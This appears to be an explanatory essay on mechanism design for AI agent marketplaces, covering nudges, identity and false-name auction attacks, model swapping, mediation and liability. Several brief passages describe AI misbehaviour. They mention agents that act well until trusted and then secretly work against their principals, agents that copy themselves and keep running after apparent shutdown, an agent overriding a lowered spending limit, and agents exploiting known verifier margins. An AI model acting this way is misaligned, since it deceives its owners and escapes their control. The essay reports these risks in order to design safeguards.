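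A nudge that affects only one user should be left to that user's judgement. When a default leads some users to give something up for others, a body that answers to all of them should set it openly. An explicit fee or payment would usually be better still, because users could see what the arrangement costs them.

### Does it matter that an agent can opt out?

Making it easy to opt out limits the harm a bad nudge can do to people, because those with the most to lose have the strongest reason to opt out. This protection is weaker for agents. Many agents keep a default even when overriding it takes no effort, though an agent that calculates well will reject any default that lowers its payoff. Copies of one model also tend to keep or reject a default together, so their choices may not show which users have unusual needs.

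The user's freedom is therefore what matters. Users need to know that a default exists, be able to tell their agents to ignore it, and be able to switch to a different agent. In the ABxLab shopping experiments, a single instruction to distrust expert recommendations nearly eliminated their effect.

Switching agents may be harder, because platforms can refuse to admit the new one. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), Pattison and colleagues think that users who are allowed to do something by hand should nearly always be allowed to have a machine do it. But they report that the preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company, points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under such a rule, a platform could admit only agents that follow its nudges.

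### Who should have authority over the rules?

Platforms now have most of the authority. They write the terms of service, block agents by technical means and can sue over agents that get around the blocks. They know their own systems best and can respond quickly to fraud or overload. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. However, platforms also profit from how they present choices, and many are building their own agents.

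Pattison and colleagues propose three principles to limit this power. Users should be able to delegate to agents any access they already have. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves. Restrictions should address concrete risks by the least restrictive means, which would rule out blocking an agent to protect the platform's own agent. These principles concern access, but they could extend to how platforms present options. A platform would then have to disclose when it shows agents different options than it shows people, or the same options in a different order, and explain why.

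Standards bodies could make such disclosures machine-readable. Existing identity standards, such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, could be extended so that an agent can prove it acts for a user. A similar standard could label each default with who set it and why. But standards bodies cannot require platforms to adopt these standards.

Governments can compel platforms, though their existing powers may not fit the problem. Pattison and colleagues argue that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat secretly slowing or blocking users' agents as a deceptive practice, but warn that recent court decisions leave the agency little room to create a general right of access. It would be sensible for legislators to set limits and disclosure duties, standards bodies to define the formats, and platforms to make day-to-day decisions within those limits.

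### A constitution for a building

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026, revised December 2026) applies a layered arrangement of this kind to buildings and energy systems, with two tiers of rules. The parties present can change ordinary rules, such as tariffs and the normal temperature range. Entrenched rules bind every agent, whoever built it, and changing one requires notice, the consent of every class of party, and human approval.

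Ghoroghi also gives a test for which tier a rule belongs in. A rule should be entrenched if letting the present parties change it could, at worst, do more harm than making it rigid. The harm from allowing changes usually falls on people who are absent, such as future tenants.

In Ghoroghi's example, an electricity grid's agent offers to pay an office building to use 120 kW less power on a summer afternoon. The tenants' agent has agreed to raise the normal indoor temperature limit from 26°C to 27°C in return for compensation, but an entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28°C. A program called the verifier checks every command against both tiers of rules before it reaches the building's equipment.

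The verifier predicts temperatures with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees. It adds this margin when checking the entrenched ceiling, which protects people outside the deal, but not when checking the ordinary limit, because the parties to that limit can settle the risk between themselves.

| Building operator's plan | Power saved | Predicted peak | Peak plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cooling water by 3 degrees | 150 kW | 27.5°C | 28.7°C | Refused |
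| Cool the building early, then raise the water by 2 degrees | 120 kW | 26.7°C | 27.9°C | Accepted |

The whole exchange takes 47 seconds. An operator that disagrees with a refusal can appeal to human auditors, and any measured breach of the ceiling triggers an audit. Mistaken approvals are easier to detect than mistaken refusals, because an overheated office leaves a record but nobody can measure what a refused plan would have done.

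The example is hypothetical, and Ghoroghi warns that real margins of error are often larger than 1.2 degrees. With a margin of 2 degrees, the verifier would also refuse the second plan. The less accurate the model, the more often the verifier must refuse useful plans to protect the building's occupants.

Ghoroghi calls the 28°C ceiling a political choice and leaves open who should make it. Tenants may also have agents they did not commission. The verifier does not protect them against nudges, because it checks whether their agent consented, not how the operator obtained that consent. If the operator pre-filled the consent form with the full extra degree and the agent left it unchanged, the log would record valid consent, and the tenants would have a warmer afternoon on terms nobody had negotiated. The ceiling would limit the harm, but preventing it would require a rule about how operators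 may present such requests.

### Disclosure, audits and published tests

Disclosure does little if it reveals only the designer's method. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows how the prosecutor designed the test and still gains nothing from the test. Similarly, an agent that knows half of the recommended products are unsuitable still needs to find out which half. Agents may also ignore a disclosure, as some models did in the cooperation experiments when they relied on similarity scores that the prompt described as random. It may be more useful to tell the user afterwards which preselected options the agent kept and what they cost.

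An audit can measure that cost directly by showing agents the same page with the nudge moved or removed. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* calls for such audits across varied interfaces, because users bear the consequences of what their agents choose. Frey and Ethayarajh's method could help auditors decide where to look, since it can screen large numbers of listings without the sellers' cooperation. However, it measures how predictable decisions are, not whether they leave users worse off, so a high score should lead to an investigation rather than a penalty.

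Published tests would let users compare agents before they choose one. In an early example, *Nudging Our Future* (Shulman, 2025) tested OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, by having it buy pencils from a test shop. When two pencils tied for the best price and rating, Operator bought the nudged one in 16 of 20 trials with each of three nudges (a "Buy Now" button, a low-stock notice and a sign of popularity). An agent with no preference would choose the nudged pencil at least that often only 0.6% of the time. But when prices and ratings varied at random, the low-stock notice had no detectable effect. A useful test therefore has to include both close and easy choices. It also has to be repeated for each new model, since these results are for GPT-4o, the model Operator ran on.

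Sellers can also read published tests and use the sentences that work best. Agents could similarly exploit a verifier whose margins they know, so Ghoroghi suggests publishing the rule for setting the margins instead of a fixed number. Testers could likewise publish their methods and scores but keep the exact sentences secret and change them regularly.

### Would a law on manipulative design protect agents' users?

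In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban dark patterns, designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product is almost sold out, and reports that fines could reach 6% of global turnover. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf.

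*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well where agents are involved. The Act is not law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

A ban on false stock claims could help users whether they or their agents read the page. Mecha-nudges are harder to regulate because they can steer an agent while leaving people about as well informed as before. A legal test based only on whether a page would mislead a person could therefore miss them. The law would also have to cover pages that lead an agent to make a worse choice for its user than it would on a neutral page, and regulators would need audits to identify those pages.

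## What breaks when agents can be copied, retrained and replaced?

Mechanism design usually assumes that its participants are fixed, but an AI agent's owner (the principal who runs it) can register the same agent under fifty names, replace the model behind it overnight, or delete it when it receives a fine.

### One bidder with two names

In a false-name attack, also called a Sybil attack, one participant poses as several. The VCG mechanism makes honest bidding a best choice only if each bidder uses one name. Suppose items A and B are for sale. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and has no use for one item alone. Bidder 2 values each item at 4, so the pair is worth 8 to it.

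If both bid honestly, Bidder 1 wins the pair and pays 8. But Bidder 2 can enter two agents under different names, one offering 7 for A and the other 7 for B. Their combined 14 beats Bidder 1's 10. VCG charges each agent the loss it causes the other bidders. Without the first agent, the others could get 10 from the items. With it, they get 7, so it pays 3. The second agent pays 3 for the same reason.

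| Bidder 2's bids | Winner | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 2 gains | True value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Bidder 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| One name, 14 for the pair | Bidder 2 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Two names, 7 each | Bidder 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Two names, 10 each | Bidder 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Bidder 2 gains 2 by using two names that offer 7 each, and the items go to the bidder that values them less. Bidder 2 gains even more by bidding higher. If each name offers 10, neither pays anything, because the other bidders' total reported value from the items is 10 whether or not that name takes part.

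*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a variant in which the attacker abandons a name after the auction. One bidder offers 100 for items A and B together, and another offers 40 for A. A third bidder wants only B, which it values at 20. It would win nothing by bidding honestly, so it bids 100 for A under one name and 60 for B under another. Both names win. The first owes 40 and the second owes nothing. The bidder then abandons the first name and keeps B for free.

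These attacks rely on a rival like Bidder 1, who values the items more together than apart. They fail in the earlier slot auction, where each agent needs only one slot. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder cannot profit from using false names under VCG when the other bidders as a group gain less from an extra item the more items they already have.

An attack can also backfire if the attacker doesn't know what its rivals want. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which a bidder values a pair of items at 1. Splitting its bid between two names lowers its payment from 0.8 to 0.6 if its rival wants both items, but raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 if the rival wants only one. The paper proves that with two bidders, honesty is an equilibrium whenever each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting a single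 item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution of values.

False names also defeat simpler rules. If each agent can take at most 11 tokens from the common pool, each of the four owners earns 13.2. An owner that registers a second agent can take 22 tokens and earn 20.4, while the others fall to 10.2 each. A fee per token is harder to exploit this way, because two agents pay the same for 22 tokens as one would. But refunds of those fees can still be exploited. If the designer gives each of five agents a quarter of the fees the other four paid, an agent that takes nothing still collects 9.9.

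The median rule for choosing a cap has the same weakness. When three agents want caps of 8, 12 and 20, the one that wants 20 can submit 20 again under two more names and move the median from 12 to 20.

### The price of making false names useless

A mechanism is false-name-proof if no participant can gain by using more than one name. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a simple example called the Set mechanism, which sells all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. In the auction above, Bidder 1 would win and pay 8. Extra names can't help a bidder, because there is only one winner and more bids can only raise the price. The Minimal Bundle mechanism improves on this by giving the winner only the items it needs and offering the rest to the next-highest bidder.

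Both mechanisms can perform badly when the small bidders are genuine. If two separate owners valued A and B at 7 each, the items should go to them, for a total value of 14. Both mechanisms would instead give the pair to Bidder 1, which values it at 10. The auctioneer sees the same three bids whether or not the small bidders are genuine.

Yokoo (2010), in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, reports a proof that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is always efficient. Gafni and colleagues cite a result that, under reasonable conditions, such an auction of m items guarantees at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, so the possible loss grows with the number of items. For nine items, the guarantee is at most 20%. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller. According to *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012), an auction has to meet a stricter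 condition if bidders can also abandon some of their names afterwards.

The results are worse for voting. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that with two options, the best false-name-proof rule is to flip a coin unless all votes agree. If 100 agents prefer one data format and one prefers the other, the majority gets its way only half the time.

### Tying names to owners

Since false-name-proof rules can have such large drawbacks, a marketplace may do better to limit the supply of names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, about 88 agents for each.

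*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to a verified principal. A marketplace could then set caps and count votes per owner, and ignore praise that an owner's agents give one another. Checking that a unique person exists is not enough by itself. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proofs of personhood rely on a person's body or social ties, while an agent's abilities can be duplicated at almost no cost.

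The auctioneer can prevent false-name bidding by checking only some identities. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* works out which checks are sufficient. Whenever one participant could profit from submitting a set of bids under several names, the auctioneer must ask at least two of those names for identification. In the example, Bidder 2 can provide identification for only one of its names, so the auctioneer removes the other, and the remaining bid of 7 loses to Bidder 1's bid of 10.

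On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to withdraw when no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check them. Even a verified owner could pay other people to lend their names, which is collusion rather than a false-name attack.

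An entry fee requires no identification, but it can keep out honest participants. In the auction, Bidder 2 can gain up to 8 by using two names, so the fee must be at least 4 per name to stop the attack. Bidder 1 gains only 2 by winning honestly, so a fee that high would also keep Bidder 1 out.

A refundable deposit costs an honest bidder much less. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of agents, sets a deposit of 10% of a job's value for each identity, so an attacker with ten identities must lock up the job's full value. But the attacker gets the money back if nobody detects the attack, so deposits work best alongside some way of linking identities to their owners.

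Reputation also works less well when agents can easily change their names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studies a game in which two cooperators earn 1 each, but a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat, change its name and earn 2 again. Players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they have proved themselves. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than the one in which newcomers are treated this way.

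Honest newcomers suffer because others don't trust them. Entry fees would make newcomers easier to trust, but would exclude participants with little to gain. Friedman and Resnick instead propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the agent's owner.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) adds that a good reputation tempts an agent to cheat as well as giving it a reason to behave honestly. It attracts more business, so the agent can steal more before starting again under a new name. Deposits reduce the temptation, but they also make honest work more expensive and can change how much effort an agent puts into quality.

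### A new model behind the same name

A verified name shows who owns an agent but doesn't guarantee how it will behave. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists the threat of model swapping, in which an agent runs an altered or malicious model under an established identity. Even an ordinary upgrade can change an agent's behaviour without changing its reputation.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. For example, unemployment might have fallen in the past when prices rose unusually fast. If a government then tries to reduce unemployment by keeping inflation high, workers come to expect it and demand higher wages, and the effect on unemployment fades.

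A language model with fixed parameters and no memory doesn't adapt in this way. Its probability of giving each answer to a prompt stays the same however long a policy has been in force. But its owner can rewrite its instructions or replace it, and its developer can train a successor on records of how agents fared under the policy. A population of agents may therefore respond to a policy in much the same way for months and then change abruptly.

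A nudge can even reduce its own effect over time. Agents that follow the default of 11 tokens in the common pool earn less than those that ignore it, so their owners have a reason to replace them. A designer who measured the default's effect before the agents were replaced would overestimate how well it works afterwards.

Lucas's solution was to base predictions on things a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. By the same reasoning, a prediction based on what agents earn should last longer than one based on a model's quirks. The earlier results fit this, since newer models bid closer to what auction theory predicts than older ones, while the strongest reasoning models accepted defaults more selectively. Upgrades therefore made the incentive-based prediction more accurate and the earlier measurement of the nudge outdated. These are only two comparisons,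 and a model can still misread a rule whose incentives are sound.

An agent's surroundings can change even if its model does not. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few rivals. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents for scarce slots. They recommend updating tests periodically but do not say how often.

Designers should retest when the agents or the rules change rather than on a fixed schedule. A nudge needs retesting whenever a widely used model, its reasoning setting or the wording of the page changes, which at the current pace of model releases means several times a year. A fee needs recalculating when the value of the resource or the number of owners changes. A strategy-proof auction needs less frequent testing, but designers should still run a short trial with each new model to check that it interprets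 the rules correctly.

Owners may switch models without saying so, so operators also need to check continuously whether a nudge still works. They can show a neutral page to a small, random share of agents and compare their choices with those of agents that see the nudge. They can also compare results over time. If agents kept a default in 90% of 400 choices last month and 80% of 400 this month, and the choices are independent, the fall is four times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

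### Choosing an agent before the game begins

Owners replace agents when a rule hurts them, but they also choose their initial agents based on what they expect other owners to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this initial choice as a game played before the agents meet.

In one of their examples, two owners, Player 1 and Player 2, send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can choose an expensive model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The table gives Player 1's payoff followed by Player 2's, after subtracting the cost of the agents.

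| | Player 1: expensive | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Player 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Player 2: expensive with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Player 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model whatever Player 2 chooses, and Player 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool, so each earns 3.90 in equilibrium. Both would earn more with expensive models and no tool, although Player 1 would gain only 0.01.

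The tool is the main source of waste. When both players use cheap models, the tool adds 0.24 to the value of the deal but costs 0.91. Player 2 buys it anyway because it also moves about 8% of the deal's value from Player 1 to Player 2.

A mediator could ban the tool. Both players would still choose cheap models, and their combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. Player 1 would gain 0.72 and Player 2 would lose 0.05, so a payment of 0.10 from Player 1 to Player 2 would leave both better off than before. A fee of 0.06 for using the tool would also persuade Player 2 to drop it.

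Sometimes the promise of a payment is enough to coordinate owners. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two owners must choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' messages. They prefer different formats, but both lose if the formats don't match. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to either owner who chooses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Ordinary language is then each owner's best choice whatever the other does, so the mediator never has to pay. The promise works only if the owners believe that the mediator could pay.

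Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation on data from bargaining between 13 models. In the equilibrium without mediation, both owners chose older Claude models. When the platform recommended pairs of models and gave vouchers to owners that followed its advice, the owners' combined payoff rose by 29.6%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. Limiting the owners to Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11%, but only after the researchers also excluded one outdated Gemini model. With that model available, the game had another equilibrium that was worse than no mediation.

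A mediator therefore has to know the payoffs well, and a single new model can change them. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that markets may correct themselves and that restrictions can discourage innovation. Platforms that sell models also have an interest in which ones they recommend. Fees on features, such as the price tool, seem safer than limiting owners to one company's models, because owners can still pay for a feature that is worth more to them than the fee.

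### Who should bear a penalty?

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to another party that has different goals and private information. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems in which one agent assigns tasks to others. The supervising agent can't see everything the others read or do, and checking it all would defeat the purpose of delegating.

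Rauba and colleagues distinguish hidden information from hidden action. A misaligned agent that behaves well until it gains its principal's trust is hiding information about its type. One that secretly works against its principal after deployment is hiding its actions. Screening and testing address hidden information, while monitoring and payments tied to results address hidden action.

A gold mine example illustrates hidden action. A miner finds gold worth either 2,000 or 500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds, but the employer can't see how hard the miner works. With no bonus for the larger find, the miner takes it easy and the employer expects to earn 1,000. A bonus of 100 makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to 1,433.

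The miner works harder because they keep the bonus. When the worker is an AI agent, it is less obvious who should receive a reward or a fine. Rauba and colleagues argue that economic models suit language models because developers train them to optimise objectives. But a penalty works only if it reaches somebody who cares about it and can change what happens, as with fines for collusion.

Penalising only the running copy achieves little, since its owner can start another. Excluding the underlying model from a marketplace affects every owner who uses it, including careful ones. Exclusion makes sense when the model has a fault that its copies share, but not when one owner gave their copy harmful instructions.

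The owner is usually the best target for penalties because it chooses the model, the instructions and the budget, and it keeps the profits. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing damage of 1,000, and an approval step that costs its owner 50 lowers the chance to 2%. An owner that must pay for the damage expects to lose 100 without the step and 70 with it, so it adds the step. If the marketplace's only response is to delete the agent, the owner has little reason to spend the 50.

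One objection is that it may seem unfair to fine owners for actions by their agents that they could not have prevented. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. They also consider agents that copy themselves and keep running after their owner believes they have been shut down.

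But an owner can influence the risk without controlling every action. It decides whether to use the agent, and if it must pay for damage, it will use the agent only when it expects to earn more than the damage will cost. It can also limit the agent's spending and access to tools. Marketplaces can help by checking an agent's authority again before each deal and allowing time to cancel. If an owner can show that the agent ignored a working limit, the case for holding the developer responsible is stronger.

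Developers should pay for damage caused by faults that only they can fix, because this gives them a direct reason to improve training. Suppose better training would reduce the risk for every customer at a cost of 5 each. If owners pay for the damage instead, developers are encouraged to make that improvement only if owners can tell which models are safer and are willing to pay more for them. Developers should not automatically pay for harm caused by an owner's instructions, or by changes that someone else made to an openly available model.

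Liability also fails when an owner can't pay for the damage. If the owner in the example has only 500, it expects to lose 50 without the approval step and 60 with it, so it skips the step. A deposit or compulsory insurance can cover the shortfall. A deposit also works when agents hire other agents and nobody can trace the chain back to an owner. The marketplace can require one before an agent starts work, and block any action that could cause more damage than the deposit would cover.
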